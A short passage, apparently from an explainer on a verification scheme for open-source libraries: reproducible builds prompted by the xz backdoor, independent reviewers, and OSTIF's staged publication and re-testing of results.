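The requirement for matching files responds to the backdoor that a contributor hid in xz. Testing the source code alone cannot show that users received a program built from that code. Comparing builds would not catch malicious code that a contributor added openly to the source, which is one reason for the independent reviewers.

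OSTIF would publish a first result when the library met every requirement except installation, and a second a year later. xz's 41,000 lines would count towards the 100 million only after the second result. Each result would list the version, the date, the models and the budget, and it would lapse if the maintainers missed a re-test.
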